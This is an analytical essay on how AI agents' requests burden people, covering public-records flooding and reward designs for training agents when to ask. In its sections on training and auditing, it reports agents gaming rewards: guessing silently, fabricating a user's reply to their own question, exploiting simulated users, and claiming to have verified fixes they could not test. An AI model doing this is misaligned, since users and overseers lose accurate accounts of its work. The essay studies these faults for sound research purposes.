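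If each answered call took a minute, pub staff spent about 33 hours on them. At $29 an hour, that is around $970, or a little under a dollar per price. A public price index may well be worth this, but the calls came over the St Patrick's Day weekend, when bartenders have less time to spare than usual. The Guinndex's press release, *AI engineer uses voice agent to call every pub in Ireland* (2026), says that the project now collects prices from the public, so the work falls to people who choose to do it.

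A limit of one question per person would have allowed all these calls. An agent that contacts strangers needs a limit on how many people it contacts, or at least a penalty for the total time it takes from them across the whole project. Otherwise it can treat each call as trivial and still use up a week of other people's work.

Freedom of information laws oblige public offices to answer requests. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes companies that collect government records and turn them into sales leads with the help of AI. Two of them, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year. A third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. At that rate, it would send more requests in a year than the 1.7 million that all US federal agencies received last year.

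Some of these requests go to Panton, a town of 660 people in Vermont, where the clerk who answers them also handles the budget, payments and tax disputes. In *Municipal Data and Records*, Sheehan (2025) told Vermont legislators that an official must check each record for information legally exempt from release, and that the staff time can easily cost far more than the fees. Testimony to the Maine Legislature describes large requests that halt a small town's ordinary business for days or even weeks. Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026) reports that the law department in Chautauqua County, New York, blamed AI for a surge in requests and sought another paralegal at a cost of $105,982.

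AI isn't responsible for all of this, since companies mined public records for decades before language models could write a request. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information* puts much of the blame on agencies' outdated systems. People also have a right to these records, and a request that is a nuisance to a clerk can still be valuable to the public. A town could avoid many separate requests for its purchasing records by publishing them once.

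AI can also make a single request more burdensome. Officials told the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that requests written with AI can be very long, repetitive and wider in scope, and can make it harder to work out what the person wants. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that some requests cite legal decisions that don't exist. Authorities must still answer these if they are otherwise valid.

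### How common the problem is

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, searched 12 countries for cases in which AI use had increased the number or complexity of submissions to a government service and strained it. It found 84 probable cases in 11 of the countries. It included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to cause the change, evidence of the change, and an official or other reputable source that attributed the change to AI.

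Information requests make up a minority of this traffic. Only 27% of the cases came from channels such as public consultations and requests for official records. The rest involved public services and courts, where people mainly want money or a decision. A benefit application or a lawsuit gives the government information instead of asking for it, even if it runs to thousands of pages, as some German court filings did. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants have trouble with reservation requests from AI assistants, but these also differ from information requests because they offer the restaurant a customer.

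Most of the surges did not come from autonomous agents, since in 87% of cases people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. They also make no claim about how much AI contributed, because only 25 cases had figures for demand over time and some of the increases they plotted began before ChatGPT existed.

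In 14 of the study's 84 cases, the government responded by making submissions harder. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Such measures are quick to introduce, but they most deter poorer people and people who struggle with computers. A company that sends thousands of automated requests can therefore make it harder for a tenant to get a document from her council.

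### Why equal requests weigh unequally

Four claimants may get the same message asking for a $200 receipt. One has it in her email and forwards it within minutes. Another paid in cash, has no car, and would lose two hours' pay to visit the shop. A third may be too ill to make the trip, and a fourth may not understand the message well enough to know that a card statement would also do.

The people who find a request hardest to answer are often those who most need the help that depends on it. Closing US disability offices, for example, deterred people who hadn't finished high school more than it deterred college graduates. Stigma adds a burden that better-off respondents rarely face. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 27% of people who probably qualified for US food benefits but didn't receive them named stigma as a barrier.

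An agent that values people's time at their wages wrongly asks more of those who earn less. Suppose again that a receipt prevents an expected loss of $20 and takes half an hour to find. The agent values that half hour at $30 for a claimant who earns $60 an hour, so it doesn't ask, but at $7.50 for one who earns $15 an hour, so it does. The poorer claimant has to prove her purchase because the agent values her time less, although losing the $200 would hurt her more. Using the same hourly rate for everyone removes this distortion, but still doesn't account for the greater harm to her if she gives up.

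To adjust each request to a person's circumstances, the agent would need to know about their health, income or reading ability. Asking would add another burden, and on the necessity view it would usually be improper. An institution can avoid asking by giving everyone the same easy options, since people who don't need them lose little by having them. The message can name the acceptable documents, allow a reply by phone or post, and set a deadline that someone who is ill could meet.

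Clearer wording won't remove every burden. *From Design To Distress* (Heggertveit and Hofmann, 2026) examined Norway's online service for financial assistance, using material from citizens and officials. It found that burdens came from organisational routines and the design of the technology as well as from citizens' limited digital skills.

### Burdens that AI tools add

Jo and colleagues interviewed ten people who had applied for the food benefits programme SNAP and been rejected at least once. The participants discussed their experiences, then tried a chatbot that answered questions about the rules. The chatbot used an official policy manual and GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

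Many participants welcomed the help. One found the chatbot's explanation of a rejection letter much more thorough than the letter, and another liked being able to ask questions all day without taking up anyone's time. But participants also described new learning, compliance and psychological burdens.

Some applicants felt they would have to learn where their data went before they could safely use a chatbot. One said she would be suspicious if a chatbot asked for her case number and would probably ring the office to check, although she regularly emailed the same kind of information to caseworkers. A request that takes seconds to answer could therefore lead to a phone call, and these applicants described waiting on hold for hours.

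Checking the chatbot's answers was another new task. Some participants wanted to confirm the answers on a government website or by phone. Five of the ten accepted the answers without checking, which saved effort but left them exposed to mistakes. An agent could reduce both the effort of checking and the risk of mistakes by linking each request to the official rule behind it, so that people could check it in one step.

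The psychological burden on applicants came from losing a person who might take their side. When one applicant had no lease to prove his housing costs, his caseworker suggested another way to prove them. Some participants feared that an AI would apply the rules more strictly or reduce applicants to a set of figures, but another thought a chatbot could help in the same way as a good caseworker. Developers could certainly train a claims agent to respond to "I don't have the receipt" by suggesting other evidence the claimant might have.

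Ten interviews can show what kinds of burden exist, but not how common they are. The participants were poor, but they weren't typical of people who struggle with forms. Jo and colleagues recruited them on Reddit and interviewed them by video. Nine of the ten had a degree, and on average they rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5. People who can't read a decision letter or don't have a computer may face burdens that none of these ten mentioned.

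Respondents may eventually have their own agents to answer for them. Schmitz and colleagues list tasks these agents could take over, including explaining rules, collecting documents and tracking deadlines. An agent could cut a half-hour search for a receipt to almost nothing. But the most capable agents cost money, so better-off claimants are likely to have them first. If an institution then notices that the average claimant replies within a minute, it may start asking for three documents instead of one, and claimants without an agent will have to find all three themselves.

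## Whether training produces restraint or silent guessing

An organisation that has decided how much a claimant's half hour is worth still has to get its agent to act on that figure. An interruption budget does this by blocking questions, without changing the model. Training tries to change the model so that it asks when it should and otherwise continues the task. But a model penalised for asking may guess instead, which looks like restraint until someone checks the result.

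Researchers have published several reward designs since late 2025 for reducing the burden that AI agents' information requests place on people. They tested these designs mostly with simulated users, on models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### What an agent learns when only success counts

If an agent is rewarded only for correct results, training will tend to favour asking people for information. When the agent can find a time zone either by reading ten old reports or by asking its supervisor, both routes earn the same reward and asking is more reliable.

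*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which penalties for asking questions removed many useful questions along with the bad ones. Without any bonus or penalty for questions, the agent asked 4.65 per task, of which 51% were good. With penalties, it asked 0.81 per task, of which 90% were good. The number of good questions per task fell from 2.39 to 0.72.

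But the same kind of reward can lead to silent guessing. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model to answer questions about financial tables. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for a company's operating loss carryforward without saying which year. A model rewarded only for correct answers asked for clarification on just 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. On the rest, it picked an interpretation and answered.

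The difference may come from how the models behaved before reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. Li and colleagues' model never asked for clarification when tested at that point, while Sun and colleagues' model already asked something in about half of vague tasks. A developer who rewards only success therefore has little control over which of the two problems the agent ends up with.

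### Charging for the user's effort

Sun and colleagues call their method PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalisation. It works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites each task's instructions to make them vague. Software problems shrink from an average of 194 words to 11.
2. The agent works on the vague version. It can use its tools or question a simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, who has the full instructions.
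3. The simulated user sorts each question by effort. A question is low-effort if the full instructions contain the answer. It is medium-effort if they don't and the user has to think before replying "I don't know". It is high-effort if the user would have to do more work, such as reading documentation or exploring the code.
4. The agent earns up to 1 for the task and a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. A third part of the reward covers the user's preferences, such as wanting only one question at a time.
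5. The training program compares eight attempts at the same task and makes the behaviour in the better-scoring ones more likely.

The table shows the results when Sun and colleagues left out parts of the reward. The agent had to find which functions in a program needed changing. The task score, out of 100, measures how well the agent's list matched the correct one.

| Training | Task score | Sessions rated low-effort | Sessions that followed the user's preferences |
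|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three (PPP) | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Compared with training on the task alone, PPP greatly increased the share of low-effort sessions and lowered the task score by only half a point. The agent also learned to tell vague tasks from clear ones. It went from asking something in 50% of vague software tasks to asking in all of them, and it still rarely asked when the instructions were precise.

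However, the effort rating combines two different faults. Sun and colleagues also rate a session as high-effort if the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague task without asking, because the user then has to find and fix the error. This is a sensible way to count the burden of a bad guess, but it means the 42.5% in the second row can't show whether the agent asked too many questions or too few in the other sessions.

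### Three runs, and what clipping does to them

The published formula limits each run's total to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the others, a step called clipping. In an example with three runs, the user has no particular preferences, and the scores assume that an agent has to ask at least one question to earn the bonus.

| Run | Reward before clipping | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|
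| Correct result after one low-effort question | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 1 |
| Wrong result after one medium-effort and two high-effort questions | 0 − 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.1 | 0 |
| Wrong result without any questions | 0 | 0 |

In the second run, the agent twice sent the user to read documentation and still failed, yet it scores no worse than an agent that failed without asking the user anything. The penalties can lower a score only if the agent has earned some reward on the task. On tasks the agent usually fails, the formula gives it almost no reason to leave the user alone.

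Clipping also cancels the bonus for a fully correct result, so the first run scores the same as a correct guess made without asking. A correct result after two high-effort questions scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as failure.

Guessing silently can therefore earn an agent more than asking. If one high-effort question would guarantee the right result, asking earns 0.5. A correct guess earns 1, so guessing earns more on average if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Sun and colleagues' evaluation counts a wrong guess as high effort, but the training reward they describe penalises only questions.

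For the $200 claim, this reward would penalise guessing too little. Suppose 40% of claims are invalid and finding the receipt counts as high effort. Paying without asking is right 60% of the time, so the agent pays. That loses an average of $80 per claim, while demanding the receipt would lose only $32.50, even if 15% of valid claimants gave up.

### What people thought of the trained agent

Sun and colleagues also tested PPP's agent with 33 people who had programming experience. In 300 sessions, these participants worked on 100 software problems with that agent, the same model before PPP training, or GPT-5, without knowing which one they were using.

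PPP's agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other models, GPT-5 and the untrained model. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions and often said the other two asked too few. The average overall rating was 3.75 for PPP's agent, 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. GPT-5 resolved 85% of problems, PPP's agent 71% and the untrained model 70%. Since PPP's agent resolved about as many problems as the untrained model, it probably rated higher than that model because of the way it interacted.

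Some participants complained that PPP's agent asked too many questions, or that its questions were generic or repeated. When they couldn't supply a detail, it sometimes kept asking for it. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other models, although it had asked almost none during training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between simulated and real effort.

The study is good evidence that programmers tolerate, and often welcome, more questions than current agents ask. It is weaker evidence about how much those questions burden people, because participants were paid $5 per task and could see the full problem description and a correct solution on their screens. They rarely had to search for anything, and they lost nothing if the agent failed.

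### Paying for informative answers

Another method, Li and colleagues' CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply in the conversation. The question's reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

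For example, if the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 20% to 80%, the reward for asking is 0.3 × ln(4), or about 0.42. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. Asking "Could you provide more context?" tends to get little reward, because the simulated user just restates the original question.

This reward can't teach an agent that never asks, so Li and colleagues added a second one based on whether the dataset labels the question as ambiguous. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous one or for asking about a clear one. The table shows the effect of each reward, with answers scored from 0 to 1.

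| Reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus ambiguity reward | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Plus both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The full method nearly eliminated silent guessing, but it also made the agent question people who had been clear. About 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 users, the agent would question about 14 of the 16 who asked something ambiguous and about 22 of the 84 who asked something clear, so around 60% of the people it interrupted would have had nothing to clarify. A different model trained with the same method, Gemma 2 9B, asked for clarification on only 3.1% of clear questions and still did so on 81.3% of ambiguous ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be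 luck.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains a separate small model, the clarifier, to decide whether an agent should ask a question. The clarifier's reward is the increase in the probability it assigns to the user's true goal, and staying silent earns zero. An unhelpful question can distract the model and lower that probability, giving a negative reward, so silence is sometimes the better choice.

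Training reduced the clarifier's interventions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Across five agents, the average success rate was 27.3% with the trained clarifier and 23.6% without one. Rewarding the clarifier instead for questions that another language model rated highly led to a lower success rate than having no clarifier, which is a reason not to train agents on how good their questions look.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a question an information reward when the user's reply changes what the agent does. It calculates the reward without needing the correct answer, by comparing the probability of the agent's actual next action given that reply with its probability if the reply had been "No information found."

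The information reward helps most when all attempts at a task score the same, because comparing their scores then teaches the agent nothing. With one model, that happened in 31–76% of cases early in training, depending on the benchmark. Kong and colleagues give the reward more weight in these cases and less when the scores differ. On a programming test, their agent completed 42.6% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best competing method.

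Like the expected-value view, these rewards depend on whether an answer would help, but not on the effort of obtaining it. The receipt for a $200 claim is highly informative, so demanding it would earn a high reward whether the claimant needed five seconds or a day to find it. InfoPO's reward also counts any change in the agent's behaviour as progress. If a claimant replied angrily and the agent apologised, the question that provoked her could earn a reward, although the reward for completing the task might offset this.

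### Paying for important, answerable questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which missing details most harm software repair. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and had an agent attempt the repairs. Missing error messages seemed to do the most harm, although the ranking is uncertain.

They then trained a model, CLARITI, to write questions for the agent. Its reward gives equal weight to four checks: the bug report doesn't already answer the questions, they aren't generic or repetitive, the user could answer them, and they concern details that matter. A set of questions that fails one check gets no credit for the later ones. Without the first check, the model could get credit for asking an easy question the user had already answered, such as what the exit code was.

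| Questions written by | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, full bug report supplied | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI showed appropriate restraint by asking none.

But asking 41% fewer questions doesn't necessarily reduce the burden by 41%. CLARITI asked more often about visible errors, such as by requesting screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, and a screenshot takes longer to supply than a version number. By Vijayvargiya and colleagues' measure, only 37% of its questions were answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5, so it saved effort mainly by asking fewer questions rather than easier ones.

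In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) give the judge that scores the agent a rubric listing the details missing from each request. In their benchmark, AskBench, a question about an unnamed patient's chest pain might lack the patient's age and medical history. During the information-gathering turns, the agent loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that targets nothing on the list. It gains 0.8 for a question that covers some of the missing details and 1 for one that covers them all. At the end, it gains 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and loses 2 if it is still asking questions.

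Training with this reward raised the agent's accuracy on incomplete requests from 33% to 62%. The share of conversations in which it asked a question after it had everything it needed rose only from 0.3% to 3%. But a second version, trained to correct users' false claims, asked such unnecessary questions in 46% of conversations where users made false claims.

The trained agents also asked more questions when the task was already clear. On a separate benchmark, the original model answered all clear tasks directly, while the two trained versions did so for only 62.5% and 50% of them. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight tasks. Still, one would expect more questions from a reward that penalises answering early twice as much as answering wrongly.

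### Paying for questions only when the answer is correct

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, reward questions only if the agent's final answer is correct. This prevents it from collecting points for a pleasant but useless conversation. With the reward for a correct answer set to 1, the formula is:

*reward for a correct answer = 1 + efficiency × helpfulness*

Efficiency is 1 after one question and falls steadily to 0 after five. A language model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. A correct answer therefore earns 2 after one very helpful question, 1.5 after three such questions, and 1 without any question. A wrong answer earns nothing.

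Both parts of the bonus are necessary. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness, the agent asked the most questions, 2.6 per maths problem. When they rewarded only efficiency, it answered too early and got 25% right, compared with 33% under the full reward.

The formula still encourages needless questions, because a correct answer after a question never scores lower than a correct answer without one. An agent that already knows the answer can gain up to one point by asking something first, if the judge finds the question helpful. The results of a test with labelled examples are consistent with this. The trained agent answered only 71% of clear questions directly, compared with 96% for GPT-4o, though it also asked for clarification on about 49% of ambiguous questions, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o.

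In a blind test on maths problems with a missing fact, the eight participants, all members of the research group, preferred the trained agent in 52% of comparisons and the reasoning model it was based on in 20%. Asking questions was unusually valuable in this test because nobody could reliably solve the problems without the missing fact.

### Telling the agent what a question costs

The methods so far fix the cost of a question during training. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put it in the agent's instructions, so that a developer can change it later. The reward is:

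*accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer*

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, and the agent loses α points for each question it asks and β points for each word. Suppose a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without saying whether they mean the men's or the women's team. A guess would score 50 on average, and an answer after clarification would score 90. If α is 10, asking nets 80, so the agent should ask. If α is 50, asking nets only 40, so it should guess. It could also answer for both teams. If that scores 90 for accuracy but takes 20 extra words, and β is 0.5, it nets 80 as well.

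This applies the expected-value view. Models that were only given the costs in a prompt didn't account for them, even when they reasoned step by step. Trained models adjusted to the costs, including values that weren't in their training.

Berant and colleagues also dealt with lucky guesses. An agent that guesses "men's" gets the full reward whenever the simulated user happens to mean the men's team, and ordinary training would reinforce the guess. They instead averaged the reward over all plausible meanings and trained the agent on the approach with the highest average.

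Someone still has to choose α, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring it from users' preferences to future work. With a single penalty per question, asking for a date of birth also counts the same as asking for proof of bereavement, although a developer could set a separate penalty for each type of request.

### How an agent can satisfy the reward without sparing the user

An agent can ask fewer questions by putting more into each one. Untrained models already do this. Vijayvargiya and colleagues quote a single question from GPT-5 Nano that asks for a user's whole build process, including the commands and any custom scripts. AskBench's reward could encourage the habit in trained agents, because it is highest for a message that covers every missing detail at once, but this is an inference from the formula, not an observed result. One AskBench checklist, about a sick child, has six items,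 including vital signs and a detailed dietary history. A parent might cope better if asked the most urgent question first.

Agents sometimes pass by guessing, as in *EgoUseBench*, and a reward for success alone would reinforce those guesses. Li and colleagues found a subtler version, in which the model wrote a clarifying question and then made up a plausible answer without waiting for the user. This was about twice as common without the ambiguity reward. An organisation that only counted questions would record these failures as attempts to consult the user.

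An agent that asks less and guesses more may also leave the user to check whether its work is what they wanted, and none of these rewards measures the time a person spends checking. Participants in the PPP study reported that its agent sometimes claimed to have verified a fix when it couldn't run the tests, which leaves the verification to the user. They said something similar about the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training caused this. It is plausible but unproven that rewards for restraint shift users' effort from answering questions to checking results.

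There is more direct evidence that the simulated user's behaviour shapes what the agent learns. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the clarifier exploits this instead of learning to ask good questions. The researchers therefore made the simulated user reveal information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Kong and colleagues likewise found that generic open questions became much more frequent when they removed the mechanism that reduces the weight of the information reward.

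Training with an unreliable respondent makes an agent ask less often. When Li and colleagues replaced their simulated user with a very small model, its replies matched what the user meant in only one of the eight cases they checked. The agent trained with it asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% for the agent trained with the original simulated user. An agent trained on claimants who often misread its questions might similarly learn to decide their claims without asking them.

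Simulated users also don't tire, take offence or give up unless someone programs them to. PPP includes a user who dislikes questions, and the agent loses a full point for asking that user anything. The penalty is the same for one question as for ten, though a real person would probably grow more annoyed with each. This may help explain why PPP's agent kept asking people for details they didn't have. In training, each such question usually lowered its score by 0.1, but had no effect once a failed run's score had been clipped to zero.

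### A penalty for stress, intrusiveness and abandonment

None of these rewards includes a term for stress, intrusiveness or abandonment. PPP comes closest to measuring burden, but it covers only effort. Suppose an airline's agent asks a bereaved passenger what her father died of. She knows the answer and can type it in seconds, so PPP would probably class the question as low-effort and might award the bonus.

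An organisation could build the missing penalty from data on real respondents. For the $200 claim, it might proceed as follows:

1. **Vary the requests at random.** Among claims that the rules allow it to settle either way, it pays some without asking and asks for a receipt in others, using several wordings.
2. **Record what happens.** It measures time, distress, intrusiveness and the abandonment of valid claims, using the logs and sample surveys described earlier.
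3. **Predict the burden.** It fits a statistical model that estimates these results for each type of request and wording.
4. **Convert the estimates into a penalty.** It expresses them on the same scale as the reward for a correct decision.

With the earlier figures, half an hour of the claimant's time is worth $14.50, and the 15% of valid claimants who abandon their claims add $27. If 5% of claimants find the request very upsetting and the organisation values avoiding each such case at $40, that adds $2. If it also values the loss of privacy at $1.50, the total is $45. A correct decision on a $200 claim earns a reward of 1, so the penalty for the request is 45 ÷ 200, or about 0.23.

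The organisation could instead program simulated claimants to give up at the measured rates and score each lost valid claim as a wrong decision. It should then leave the $27 out of the penalty, or it would count abandonment twice. Either way, it also has to penalise wrong decisions made without asking, since penalising only questions would push the agent towards silent guessing. It should also let scores fall below zero, so that burdening someone still lowers the score when the claim is decided wrongly.

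An organisation would need about 1,500 valid claims in each group to distinguish reliably between an abandonment rate of 3%, the break-even point in the earlier example, and one of 5%. Rare but severe distress would be even harder to measure.

The trained agent might also find wordings that the statistical model wrongly rates as harmless, so the organisation would have to repeat the survey after training. An organisation that values distress and privacy at a few cents will get an agent that asks grieving people intrusive questions whenever the answers are slightly useful. For questions such as the cause of a father's death, a rule against asking is safer than putting a price on the question.

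## How an agent's requests can be audited

If a claims agent sends half as many requests after training, the organisation can't tell from that figure whether the agent has stopped asking for things it could look up or has started guessing. An auditor has to establish which requests were needless, which necessary ones the agent never made, and how much the requests burdened the people who received them.

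Needless and missing questions are fairly easy to identify on a benchmark because the researchers know which details they removed. Ask-F1 combines both kinds of error in one score. Nobody has removed known details from a real claimant's file, so an auditor has to work out what the agent needed to know.

### Counting requests against the fewest that would do

*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) offers a method for auditing an agent's requests. It uses 169 imperfect versions of 63 work tasks, such as rescheduling meetings or splitting bills, made by leaving facts out, adding irrelevant material, introducing contradictions, or combining these. The agent can search files or question a simulated user.

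The method for finding how many facts an agent needs is to work out the right output for each combination of values the unknown facts could have, then look for the smallest set of facts whose true values leave only one possible output. Suppose an organisation pays a $200 claim only if the purchase was recent and the rules cover the item, and the agent doesn't know whether either condition is met.

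| Recent purchase? | Covered item? | Right decision | Fewest facts that settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pay | 2 |
| Yes | No | Refuse | 1 (the item) |
| No | Yes | Refuse | 1 (the date) |
| No | No | Refuse | 1 (either) |

The agent's score is then:

*excess requests = facts requested − fewest facts that settle the output*

The score counts the facts an agent asks for instead of its messages, so the agent can't improve it by packing four questions into one message. If the agent asks for the same fact again in a later message, the fact counts again.

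In one task, a model called HY4 had to reschedule some meetings. Two facts from the user would have been enough, but it requested four, so its excess was 2. In its second message, it asked again about the length of the meetings and whether to notify people of the changes, although a document it had been given included an instruction to send a notification for each rescheduled meeting.

The score relies on hindsight, which can be unfair to an agent. If the purchase in the table was too old but the item was covered, the agent needs only the date. An agent that asks about the item first will still have to ask for the date, so it gets an excess of 1 for a sensible question. An auditor should therefore treat a small excess as a reason to read the conversation, not as proof of a fault.

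### Correct results that rested on guesses

Xu and colleagues tested nine models once on every version. On the easier tasks, imperfect instructions lowered the success rate by 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. They also increased the average number of facts requested from about zero to 1.4.

On easier tasks with imperfect instructions, 22.7% of successful outputs were ungrounded, meaning the agent got the right result without obtaining all the facts it needed. Some agents had guessed what the user wanted, while others had not read all the relevant files, so the figure covers more than failures to ask questions.

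The table shows results for five of the models on the 23 easier tasks that lacked exactly one fact.

| Model | Average facts requested | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with the necessary facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.0 | 83% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.5 | 78% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 78% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 52% | 26% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.2 | 52% | 22% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on only one fewer task than GPT-6 Astra, but nearly half of its successes were ungrounded, while none of GPT-6 Astra's were. An organisation that audited only outcomes would have considered the two about equally reliable.

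In failed runs, all nine models requested fewer facts on average than the minimum. Often the missing question was probably the reason for the failure. In one task, the number of camping supplies to buy depended on whether to count a friend's conditional promise to bring some. GPT-5.5 decided without asking not to count it, ordered four sleeping pads, and failed. A run can also fall below the minimum because it ends before the agent asks.

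Averages can hide an agent's failure to ask for facts it needs. An agent that asks for two facts too many in one task and two too few in the next has an average excess of zero, so an auditor should report excess and missing requests separately.

The method has been shown to work only where an output has a limited number of possible versions. Xu and colleagues could not establish a minimum for the harder tasks, such as turning 3,930 IT service records into a four-sheet workbook. Eight of the nine models asked the user almost nothing on those tasks, and nobody can tell from the score whether that was too little. The method is much better suited to a decision to pay or refuse a claim.

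Even in this controlled test, 78 of the 2,088 runs lacked a complete record of the agent's requests. GPT-5.5 also played the user and judged the agents' documents, although it was one of the nine models being compared.

### What usage logs reveal about a deployed agent

The developer's logs are the most obvious source of evidence about an agent in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the software vendor Cosmic, on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until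 it stops.

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns by the reason it had stopped. The table lists the five most common reasons and something an auditor would still need to find out about each.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | What an auditor would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Whether the user cared which one it took |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Whether Claude could have run the test itself |
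| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Whether the project's files held the answer |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | Whether the task required that much access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Whether the user could easily have undone the action |

These shares don't measure how burdensome the requests were, since a two-second approval and a half-hour test each count as one stop. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before acting, may affect how often it asks.

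Human interruptions may show where an agent failed to ask a question. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Claude probably should have requested some of this information, but the published categories don't separate these cases from ordinary mistakes. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They were also more likely to let it act without approving each step, so their higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that Claude served them worse.

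The findings on Claude Code may not apply to an insurer's claims agent, because Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who chose the tool and want its results. When another company builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic can't reliably link the agent's separate requests to the model into sessions, so it can't follow one claimant's case from start to finish. The insurer could follow the case, but it would be auditing itself.

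### Public comment and central review of government forms

The US government has reviewed its own information requests for decades. The Niskanen Center describes the procedure for a new form under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The agency publishes a notice and accepts comments for 60 days. It then sends the form to OMB, the White House's budget office, and publishes a second notice, which allows at least 30 more days for comments. An OMB official reviews the form, sometimes with specialists in statistics or privacy. Approval lasts at most three years, after which the agency has to repeat the process.

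The public rarely comments on the forms that agencies propose. *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined 161 forms that agencies had opened to comment for 60 days. Only 35 received any comments, and only 10 received comments about the estimated burden. Comments on two of those 10 led the agency to change its estimate. In one case, a trade association wrote that developing a label for organic food and getting it approved took 10 to 60 hours, and the Department of Agriculture raised its estimate from one hour to ten.

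That correction shows how much an agency can learn from people who have to answer. But officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that they assumed an estimate was accurate if nobody commented on it. It is more likely that few people read official notices. For 25 of the 200 forms in GAO's full sample, the notices didn't contain enough information for the public to judge the estimate.

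Central review also missed simple mistakes. The Department of Transportation left a 30-second task out of its estimate for vehicle inspections, which understated the burden by about 450,000 hours a year. Neither the department's reviewers nor OMB noticed. In a Niskanen Center report, a former official in the OMB office that does these reviews argues that the reviews can greatly reduce burden but are worthwhile for only a small fraction of forms.

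An earlier GAO report suggests why some reviews achieve more than others. In 12 case studies, agencies' internal review before a form went to OMB did not reduce the burden at all. The Internal Revenue Service, by contrast, chose a few forms each year for detailed analysis and consulted the people who filled them in and those who used the answers. By its own account, it saved more than 200 million hours in about three years, though tax forms offer unusually large savings because so many people complete them.

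The procedure can keep agencies from learning what respondents experience. OMB said in 2016 that agencies could generally watch people try out a form without going through the full procedure. According to the Niskanen Center, some agency officials kept insisting on it for years, because nobody gets into trouble for being too cautious. OMB had to issue clearer guidance in 2024.

If an organisation made staff sign off every type of question its agent asks, the sign-off could become a formality. Studying the ten most common or most upsetting requests in depth would probably achieve more.

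### Sludge audits

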